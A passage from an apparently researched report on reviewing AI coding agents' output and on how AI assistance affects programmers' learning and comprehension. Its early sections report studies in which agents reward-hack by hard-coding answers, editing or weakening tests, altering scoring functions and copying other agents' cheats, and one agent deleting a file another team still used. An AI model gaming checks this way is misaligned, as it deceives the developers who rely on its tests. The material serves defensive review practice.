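How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for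 Opus 5.5), but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is wider. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than faked test results. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will tamper with a particular test suite, but they are a good reason to recheck the review routine whenever a team switches to a cheaper model.

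The wording of the request matters too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent do so. The experiments were designed to study cheating, so the figure does not carry over to everyday work. Still, a plan that says "done when the test passes" is close to the instruction those agents received. The developer should keep that line because she needs a clear criterion, but add that she will also run tests the agent has not seen.

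Restricting what the agent can change can make cheating much less common. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that scored the work. Simple hardening of the environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. For the booking service, hardening could mean that the agent cannot write to the folder with the clock-change tests. However, in the same study, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. Passing tests may therefore be least reliable for the difficult files, where developers most want to rely on them.

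An agent that misunderstands a request can write code and tests that share the misunderstanding. Suppose 80 of every 100 changes are correct and all 80 pass their tests. If the agent writes the tests and half of the 20 faulty changes also pass, one in nine passing changes is faulty. If somebody else writes the tests and only a tenth of the faulty changes pass, one in 41 is faulty.

One participant in the Microsoft study thought people could ignore the source code if they took full responsibility for tests that captured everything the product's designers wanted. That is right in principle, but few test suites come close, and most leave out security, speed and maintainability. A passing test deserves weight when the agent could not edit it, when the expected answer came from someone other than the agent, and when the test fails on code known to be wrong. The developer can check the last condition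 in a minute by breaking the code on purpose and rerunning the test.

### Reviewing the date library in order

The developer reviews each unit of the date-library plan as it arrives and works in the same order each time. One of the interviewed developers described a similar routine in which he looks over the whole change, goes to the key areas, and leaves the smaller things until last.

The developer checks scope first, because this takes a minute and needs no understanding of the code. She compares the list of changed files from version control with the plan. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, distinguishes between agents that fail to follow instructions and agents that make changes nobody requested. Unrequested changes can be useful, such as adding a missing check for an empty value, but the developer still has to read them.

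Unrequested changes also seem to be common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a language model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 1.2% as test tampering. These reports are unverified, and test tampering may be underreported because users are much more likely to notice an extra file than a doctored test. When checking for unrequested changes, the developer should therefore also look for edits to existing tests. If the agent has weakened a test, passing it no longer shows that the code works.

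Next, while she is still fresh, she reads every line of the risky files: the code for repeating bookings, the migration script, the code that reads the new date format, and the list of dependencies, where an unexpected package might appear. She does this before reading the agent's summary, because the summary might lead her to see what the agent intended instead of what it wrote.

Then she tries the program on a test copy of the service. She creates a weekly booking for a London customer, starting at nine on Monday 19 October 2026. The clocks in London went back on Sunday 25 October, so the 168-hour rule puts the next booking at eight on 26 October. If the business promised nine o'clock, it should be at nine. She checks the booking page, the calendar and the confirmation email. Trying it by hand can turn up things nobody thought to test, such as an email that still shows the old time.

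She then turns to tests that don't depend on the agent. The old code is an independent standard for everything that should stay the same, so the tests from the plan's first unit have to pass on both the old and new versions. For the clock-change rule, she writes the expected answers herself, from what the business promised, before she looks at what the code returns. These include the spring case, where a booking at nine on 22 March 2027 should repeat at nine on 29 March, but the 168-hour rule gives ten. If she wants more cases than she is willing to write, she can give the rule to a separate agent session that has no access to the new code, and check its expected dates by eye.

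She reviews the mechanical edits last and can read just a sample of them. Suppose 36 of the 40 files contain only routine replacements and she reads ten at random. If four of the 36 share a mistake, she has a 75% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one file has a mistake, her chance is 28%. Random sampling therefore suits repeated errors, and she has to rely on the tests to catch isolated ones. She can do better by sorting the edits by type, reading one or two of each, and reading every edit that fits no type, however small.

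### Prompting again, fixing by hand or starting over

Asking an agent to fix a fault found in review takes little time, but reading the result takes longer. Suppose a developer needs two minutes to describe a correction and 12 minutes to reread the whole diff, but could make the change herself in five. Prompting would take 14 minutes, so it is faster to make the change herself. If the tool shows only what changed since her last review, and that takes two minutes to read, prompting takes four minutes, one less than making the change herself.

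Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it hard to bring an agent back once it had gone off course. One said that giving it the right context did not work, so he would stop the agent, improve the prompt and start again. Another noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour in one session, the agent began doing things he hadn't asked for. These are impressions from 2025, and newer models handle long sessions better, but starting over also removes the failed attempt from the conversation. Vaid found that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and that 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An agent's own failed attempt is not the same as a teammate's cheat, but it seems unwise to leave one in the conversation and rely on telling the agent not to repeat it.

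| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| One wrong line, and she knows the right one | Fix it by hand |
| The right approach, with the same slip in 12 files | Prompt again, with one corrected file as the example |
| A missing case that she can describe exactly | Write a failing test for it, then prompt again |
| The wrong approach, such as a hand-made date calculation in place of the new library | Start over with a better plan |
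| A fault that survives two corrections | Start over, or write that part by hand |
| A weakened test or a hard-coded answer | Discard the unit, make the tests read-only and start a new session |

A developer who commits each unit of code after reviewing it loses only the current unit if she starts over. She should also include what she learned from the failed attempt in the new request, since otherwise the agent will probably make the same mistake in the fresh session.

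### What the interface can do

The effort of reviewing code depends largely on how the tool presents the change. The simplest improvement is to keep diffs small, which a tool can do by stopping for review after each step of the plan.

Large diffs are easier to read when the tool groups changes by purpose, but most tools sort them by file name, so a decision about time zones may appear between two routine edits. Maddila and colleagues built a system at Meta, called ARCTIC, that works out what the developer intended and how far the code departs from that intention. One model lists the intentions from the conversation, the plan and any linked documents, without seeing the code. A second describes in plain language what the code does. It reads only the code, so the agent's own account of its work can't influence the description. A third compares the two descriptions and gives a drift score from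 0, for a perfect match, to 100. If the listed intention is "prevent the application from hanging" and the code adds a time limit to an outside call, the score should be low.

On 118 changes that people had also scored, the system's ratings agreed closely with theirs (0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a trial with Meta's developers, showing the scores reduced drift by a further 5.76 points, a modest gain. But if nobody mentioned the clock change when discussing the booking service, the list of intentions will not include it, and code with the wrong rule can get a perfect score.

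After a correction, the tool should show the developer only what has changed since she last reviewed the code. If she commits the code she has reviewed, the next diff in version control will contain only the new edits. The tool should also track whether each problem has been fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a comment thread and repairing the fault are three different outcomes. It cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, though they may have resolved some of them without repairing the fault. The safest record of a repair is a test that failed before the correction and passes after it. The whole test suite has to run again even if she reads only the new lines, because a new edit can break code she has already approved.

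Explanations are most useful next to the code they explain. Ivie, a tool Yan and colleagues presented in 2024, places short explanations of anything from a single expression to a whole block beside newly generated code. In their study, programmers understood generated code better with Ivie than with a baseline tool.

The explanations also have to be right. In *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) reviewed 31 studies, from 2022 to 2024, of AI tools that help people understand code, and found that the explanations were often inaccurate or unclear. Models have improved since, but even a perfect explanation describes only what the code does. The note "Adds 168 hours to the start time" beside the booking code would help only a reader who knows that this is a mistake.

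When a change spans many files, one interviewed developer has the agent diagram how data moves through the pull request, then checks that the parts connect as he expected. The diagram helps him find his way around the change, but it is only weak evidence that the change is correct, because the same agent wrote the code.

### A second model as reviewer

Many teams now have another model review the code before or instead of a person. A model can review many files without the boredom that affects people, and it can be good at spotting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added little to the detection of cheating. Hidden tests still catch honest mistakes, which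 a judge looking for cheating may miss.

AI reviewers are less good at choosing what to comment on. According to Maddila and colleagues, they comment too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance, which human reviewers care about most. To address this, Meta built Spotlight, a component that proposes places in a diff that deserve attention. A second pass discards any proposal that fails one of five tests, such as whether its claim is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept it, and the developer sees only the few most severe. On a benchmark of about 300 changes, Spotlight did 2.4 times as well as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed a comment at all, and used a fifth as many tokens.

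The benchmark counted only problems that a reviewer could find from the diff. This is a reasonable way to compare two models, but it leaves out faults that depend on something outside the code, such as the Monday bookings. So the AI reviewer should also get the plan, including the time-zone rule. It should work in a new session without the first agent's summary and back each serious complaint with a failing test. The developer can run a test in seconds, but assessing a paragraph of criticism takes as much judgement as assessing the code did.

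### Reviewer workload

Companies turn to AI reviewers mainly because people can't keep up with the amount of code to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that within a year, significant lines per change landed by a person grew by 105.9% and changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines to review. The share of changes that received a timely review fell.

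He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it after ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. Yet the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes.

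This is the best evidence in favour of lighter review, but it has limits. Reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed and traced to a change, and a fault that appears when the clocks change may go unnoticed for six months. The company was also unusually well equipped and had newer code, which tools handle more easily. In its oldest repositories, the number of pull requests barely rose.

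Many pull requests that agents submit to public projects have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 5,350 (16%) had a recorded review that involved a person. Some maintainers surely read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that people reviewed is higher than 16%.

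Whether code gets reviewed may depend less on whether AI wrote it than on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects, where people other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

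In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which reviewers needed more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Someone who sends on an agent's work unread saves time but makes more work for a colleague, so the developer of the booking service should finish her own review before she asks anyone else for one.

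AI reviewers have not clearly reduced the work of reviewing code. Of the 2,590 people who answered the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI for review, and they reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who had not. The correlation is weak (0.16), and it may arise because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers had more pull requests to deal with, from both people and bots, after their projects switched on GitHub Copilot's reviewer, although the ones from people became smaller. Quick feedback seems to attract more contributions.

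A team can respond by reserving human review for the changes that most need it. Meta's RADAR system filters changes by author and source, estimates each one's risk with a trained model, and runs an AI review and automatic checks. If a change passes, RADAR merges it without waiting for a person. Its median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. In the booking service, changes to files that only display dates could go through such a system, but a person should always review the code for repeating bookings and the migration script.

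A developer also has to limit how much work she starts. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) puts code review at 10% to 15% of developers' time, which is 48 to 72 minutes of an eight-hour day. If an agent's change takes 20 minutes to review properly, she has time for two or three a day. If she runs ten agents at once, she will have to give up other work to review their changes, or merge most of them without proper review.

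## What AI assistance does to programming skill and understanding

A developer can review an agent's code only if she knows enough to judge it. She used to learn much of this by writing code, but she writes far less when she uses an agent.

Using an agent could harm the developer of the booking service in three ways. If she has never used the new date library and the agent switches the service to it, she may finish the job without learning how the library works. She may not understand the new code for repeating bookings, even though she approved it. And if she has fixed time-zone bugs by hand for ten years, she may get worse at it once agents do it for her.

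Researchers test skill formation by having people do a task with something unfamiliar and then testing them on it without AI. They test comprehension with questions about code the person has just produced or changed. To test skill loss, they would have to measure an ability programmers already have, let them work with AI for months, and measure it again without AI. Several teams have run experiments on skill formation and comprehension, but none appears to have run one on skill loss among programmers.

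### Learning a new library

The most direct evidence on learning comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. More than half had been programming for seven years or more.

Each person had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, could see their code, and could write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible.

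Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven concepts from the Trio library. Participants had to find errors, read code and answer conceptual questions, but did not have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want syntax errors to affect the scores.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, or two grade points, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The effect size was 0.738 (p = 0.010), measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile without it.

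The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.391), though all 26 members finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study, and the speed difference was no longer significant. An assistant may therefore save some time that would have taught the developer little about the new library.

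The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to resolve them alone. One common error came from passing Trio the result of calling a function instead of the function itself. Working out why that fails teaches a person how Trio starts its tasks. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary the number of errors independently of the AI.

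### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
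| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 86% comes from two people who chose to ask follow-up questions, so the table does not show that a developer who delegates the code can more than double her score by spending another four and a half minutes on questions. People who ask questions after the work is finished may be more curious than others, or may already know more about this kind of programming, and would probably have scored well anyway. To measure the effect of the questions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask them.

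The table is also weaker evidence in favour of AI than it appears. Weighted by the number of people, the six scores average about 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged about 66% to 68%. The seven people who asked only about concepts and the three who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI. Careful use of the assistant seems to have preserved learning, but only two people clearly did better than the average person without AI.

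People who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same. This comparison is also limited because participants chose their own method, but it gives no reason to think that a tool would teach developers more by making them retype code.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured knowledge of a library that a developer could use in other projects. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked whether people understood a program that an agent had written for them. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

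Half the students had an agent that edited their files and showed each change as a diff to accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Neither group worked without AI, so the study compares AI that writes the code with AI that leaves most of the writing to the user.

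Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (d > 0.80, p < 0.002). Half the questions tested recall, such as which functions the code contained or which of two equivalent snippets the student had used. The other half tested reasoning about what a snippet was for and how changing it would affect the website. Students could see the snippets in the questions but not the rest of their code.

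The gap appeared in three of the four question types, but not in predicting how the website would change, which is a central part of comprehension. A developer who cannot remember which functions her code contains can open the file and look, so the recall questions make the practical harm look larger than it is. But the agent users also did worse at explaining what their code was for.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their own game, using only the limited chatbot. They had to add a way to win by occupying the four corners, colour the symbols, and add a reset button. The agent users did slightly better than the others, even though they understood their code less well.

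Balepur and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which the agent left students with better code to build on but less knowledge of that code. Among students whose original games were equally complete, the chatbot users did better on the extension. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the agent had raised the quality of its users' first games. A student who built an equally good game with only the chatbot was probably already a stronger programmer, and would be better at extending it for that reason too.

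AI assistance also made it harder to judge programmers' skill and understanding from their finished work. When both groups used the agent, students with a weak background in web development submitted games as accurate as those of stronger students but understood their games less well.

### Copied prompts and accepted edits

In Balepur and colleagues' study, some of the 27 agent users accepted edits without looking at them, because sending a new prompt automatically accepted any pending changes. The same students may have handled other edits differently.

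| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Score on questions about their code | Score on background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected or rewrote them | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted them file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Students who accepted edits file by file scored 16 points higher on comprehension than those who accepted them automatically. They had also scored 11 points higher on a web programming quiz before the task, so part of the difference probably reflects what they already knew. Even so, they scored below the average of the chatbot users, so reviewing diffs may not replace the understanding that comes from writing code.

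The prompts showed a similar pattern. About 79% of them copied or restated the task's requirements, and the 25 of 27 students who wrote at least one such prompt averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students with a similar background sometimes told the agent which piece of code to write, such as which page element should display whose turn it was, and they averaged 74%. Six students asked the agent to explain the code and averaged 64%. That is well below the 86% in Shen and Tamkin's study, which is another reason not to read much into the 86%, a score that came from two people.

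Students recognised that the agent weakened their understanding but preferred it anyway. On a five-point scale, those who had used the chatbot rated their wish to use an agent for new tasks at 3.9, to use the chatbot at 2.7, and to be able to switch between the two at 4.1. One agent user rarely reviewed the edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". So a company that chooses tools by developers' preferences will probably not choose the ones that help them understand their code.

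### When the developer can look at the code

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, tested how well people understood code they had just written, and let them reread it, as developers usually can at work. The 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. After each task, they had 20 minutes to answer questions about their code, with no help other than the code itself.

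The median participant completed 84 out of 100 points of the task with AI and 35 without. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, a difference of one wrong answer at about eight questions per task. Participants using AI finished much more work but understood it slightly less, which many employers would accept.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 students, university staff and professional developers understood code by asking them to find faults in it. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then secretly planted faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, in all three pieces.

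| Code | Faults found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People evidently learn something about code by producing it with an assistant, since they found more faults in it than in unfamiliar code. Programming took them an average of 14 and a half minutes with the assistant and nearly 25 minutes by hand, while searching for faults took only 30 seconds longer in the assisted code. However, the share of faults they found was 8.5 percentage points lower in the assisted code than in code they wrote by hand. With four faults to find, that means about one person in three missed a fault they would have caught in their own code.

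Participants searched single methods for faults soon after writing them, when memory helps most. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code and 34% of those they found in assisted code. A developer who returns after six months will have forgotten much of both, and nobody has measured whether the gap is larger or smaller by then.

Participants did not use the time they saved to check their code more. The screen recordings showed no obvious difference between the two conditions in how often people ran or tested their code, and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. Participants who took most of their code from the assistant and copied the task description into their prompts were slower to find the faults.

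### Working in an existing codebase

Most professional programming changes existing systems, so developers need to understand code that neither they nor the agent has just written. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2026) had 15 graduate students add two similar features to a sports website with about 3,800 lines of code, one without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot. After adding each feature, the students answered questions about the website's code, such as which files a new error message would affect or what would happen if someone removed a function.

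With Copilot, students finished the first part of a feature in about half the time (10.5 minutes instead of 21) and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their comprehension scores did not differ significantly (48% with Copilot and 52% without, p = 0.59).

A study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate effect, so this result does not show that Copilot is harmless to comprehension. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so by the second feature they already knew the website and should have scored higher. This makes the lack of improvement more notable, although they may also have been tired by then. The study does show that people can get much more done in a codebase without understanding it any better.

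Students with above-average comprehension went from writing or inserting code to inspecting it about 11 times in a session, compared with about twice for the other students. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's replies, while the others spent 24%. Inspecting code may build understanding, but people who already understand more may also inspect more, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

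Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, also found little difference on average. Their 21 students changed a web application of about 250 files, and scored 0.59 out of 1 on comprehension with ChatGPT and 0.62 without. Eight students labelled "AI-steered" averaged only 0.36, and none could finish a second, similar task without AI. But three of those eight had worked without AI from the start. The researchers also used the students' drawings of the system to decide who belonged in the group, and those drawings counted towards the comprehension score, so the group was partly defined by low scores. The study therefore does not show that relying on AI caused them.

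Developers' own accounts are more favourable. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, a 2026 study of what AI has let developers do, one participant said he could start work on a new codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. Other participants used AI to set themselves learning steps and exercises. These developers asked the AI to help them understand, whereas most of Qiao and colleagues' students used it to produce code. Ten of the 15 students said it had not helped them understand the website. Both accounts can be right. Knowing enough to start on a codebase is different from being able to predict what a change will do to it, and the developers who reported quick starts did not take a test.

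### How juniors become seniors

Becoming a senior engineer takes years of doing small tasks under someone who knows more. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea about whether beginners still get those tasks. Six were senior engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work.

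The seniors said that AI let them do the routine coding, initial debugging and documentation they would once have passed to a junior. One startup founder had let many juniors go and noticed "no impact whatsoever" on productivity, but a senior at a large company said that juniors there still did much the same work, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors in large companies, though they base this on only that one interview.

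The students described a similar loss at university, where they could now get good marks without the struggle that assignments used to involve. One said, "I don't know what not to do", because he had seen only good examples. A senior, interviewed separately, said that people become senior by knowing how work should not be done. This matches Shen and Tamkin's suggestion that people learn to debug by running into errors. Another student wanted to do his assignments himself but gave up when classmates who used ChatGPT got nearly perfect scores.

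Yu and Moon recruited from their own networks and did not measure anyone's skill. The students had no jobs, so the evidence about what juniors miss at work comes entirely from seniors. The fall in entry-level hiring is also hard to attribute to AI. Yu and Moon cite a 25% fall in entry-level job postings at the 15 largest US technology firms between 2023 and 2024, but the market for such jobs had begun to weaken in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Better tools will not solve the problem if companies do hire fewer juniors, because the tools can only teach people who have the job.

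Senior programmers can rely on their experience to judge AI's output only as long as they retain the skills it gave them. One founder thought his generation's twenty years of experience made it safe, saying, "Therefore, we are fine."

### Whether experienced programmers lose skills

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade probably holds for programmers too, but no published study appears to have tested experienced programmers without AI before and after a long period of using it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but it recorded how they perceived their work and productivity, not how well they could program unaided. The engineers' attention shifted modestly towards verification.

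A survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), gives some idea of which skills get less practice. Developers reported that with AI they searched documentation and forums much less, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and had less control over design and architecture. They also lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. They reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as much as they did without AI. If they are right, they are still practising the most valuable skills, but in different ways. Less practice does not prove that a skill has weakened, and people are poor judges of gradual changes in their own ability.

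The closest measured case comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the rate at which these doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Other researchers have raised serious objections. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. Only 19 doctors took part, and the study did not report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of AI did not improve detection, so it is unclear why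 doctors would come to depend on it.

The medical study is therefore a reason to test programmers, but it does not provide an estimate of the result. The analogy is also loose, because an endoscopist repeats one visual search many times a week, while a programmer's work varies and reviewing diffs still gives practice in reading code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also found in a survey that many programmers choose to work without the agent, to practise or to understand a problem.

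### How far the objections go

Shen and Tamkin's participants worked with Trio for at most 35 minutes and took the quiz immediately afterward. They earned a flat fee and had no reason to expect to use the library again. A developer who uses Trio with an AI assistant every day for a month might catch up with colleagues who learned it by hand, or she might ask the assistant each time and never learn it. The experiments don't show which is more likely, but they do show that finishing a task with AI is weak evidence that someone has learned from it. This matters to any company that relies on its staff to learn on the job.

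The studies used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other models that newer ones have far surpassed. This matters less for learning than it seems, because Shen and Tamkin's assistant could already write the full solution to both tasks. A stronger model could not have done more of the work, though it might have explained the solutions better. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect agents to reduce learning further by requiring less of the user.

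The age of the models matters more when estimating how much poor understanding hinders developers. Balepur and colleagues tested whether students could extend their games using a chatbot that gave only short snippets. A developer in late 2026 would ask an agent to add a reset button and would probably get a working one in a minute. The task therefore measures how well people can extend their code when an agent is unavailable or has failed, which is rarer than it used to be.

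It is fair to object that most participants were beginners in the studies by Balepur, Qiao and Alakmeh and their colleagues, which used students. The objection applies less to Shen and Tamkin, whose participants scored lower with AI at every level of experience, although only four had fewer than four years. Their result therefore applies to experienced developers who are learning something new. Whether those developers get worse at what they already know is a separate question that tests on beginners could not answer.

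**Some of the lost skills may not matter**, and this is the hardest objection to dismiss. Programmers have stopped practising many things that tools now do for them, and few would want to go back. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some teams knowingly accept code they do not understand. When it breaks, they have an agent fix the bug, then rerun the tests that check whether everything else still works. If the agent succeeds, the team has repaired the code without having to understand it.

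The same teams become more dependent on the agent each time, and they are worst off when it fails. By then nobody is familiar with the code, and the agent could not find the fault. Developers have to debug the code themselves, and debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. How much this matters depends on how often agents fail at repairs and how much harm a failure does, so a team that builds an internal dashboard can reasonably accept more risk than one that handles payments.

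Whether forgetting matters also depends on the kind of knowledge. The developer of the booking service can safely forget the new library's function names, since an agent or a search will supply them in seconds, but she needs to remember what the business promised its Monday customers, because the code may not record it.

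## Choosing which effort to leave to the developer

A tool designed only to save time would handle both the new library's function names and the rule for Monday bookings, though the developer of the booking service can safely forget only the function names.

Deliberate friction is effort that a tool's design leaves to the developer, or adds, to make her think at that point. It always takes time and often annoys people, so a designer has to choose the few places where the understanding the developer gains is worth it.

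### Effort that delays and effort that teaches

Typing boilerplate and confirming harmless commands take time but almost no thought, and the confirmations also lead to approval fatigue. A designer can remove both tasks without harming anyone's skill. Other steps make the developer commit to an explanation, such as why a function waits for the database, or to a prediction, such as which date it will return. If she is wrong, she learns which part of the code she had misunderstood.

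*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang et al., 2024) compared seven kinds of added effort. In the study, 82 students from a data structures course received AI-generated solutions to four tasks. One group could use the code at once. Each of the others had to complete an exercise first, such as retyping the code, putting its scrambled lines in order, or finding errors that a model had added. One exercise hid the code and asked the student for the next step, then revealed the line that carried it out. In another, the student stepped through the code and predicted the values of its variables. Everyone then solved two similar tasks without AI.

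Students who retyped the code took 17 minutes on average, compared with 10 for those who used it directly, and one called the retyping "tedious". Those who had to say what came next took 15 minutes and later scored 58.3 without AI, while the students who had used the code directly scored 31.5. With about ten students in each group, even that difference was not statistically significant.

It did not hold up in a second experiment, in which 42 students tried improved versions of the two most promising techniques as well as plain code. They averaged 64.3 after predicting values, 57.6 after plain code and 55.0 after the next-step questions, and again the differences were not significant. The next-step questions seemed to give students a slightly more accurate idea of their own ability. The correlation between their confidence and their later scores was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for plain code,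 but a gap that small could be chance. The two experiments are therefore much better evidence of how burdensome each kind of effort is than of how much students learn from it.

The experiments also show that a useful kind of question can slow people down without helping them. In the second experiment, the prediction technique included roughly eight questions about values and nearly four about the purpose of the code, and students took 2.7 times as long as with plain code. Some found the questions too simple or repetitive. A student in the first experiment had wanted a "skip button" for straightforward sections. Asking for a prediction is worthwhile only if the developer might get it wrong.

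### The Explanation Gate

The strongest result in favour of such questions comes from Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. "Epistemic debt" is his term for the gap between what a person's software does and what the person understands of it. He built an extension for the code editor Cursor that keeps AI-generated code out of a project until the learner has explained it. He calls this the Explanation Gate, and it works as follows:

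1. The learner asks the AI for code and tries to apply it. The extension treats any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters at once as AI-generated, and holds it.
2. A window covers the editor and asks the learner to explain the code's causal logic, including how it handles state updates. State is the data the program currently holds, such as the list of courses a student has chosen.
3. A second model scores the explanation from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan used GPT-4o for this and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the code, because a model may favour text in its own style.
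4. If the score is 1 or 2, the learner gets two or three guiding questions, which do not give away the answer, and tries again.
5. If the score is 3 or more, the code goes into the project.

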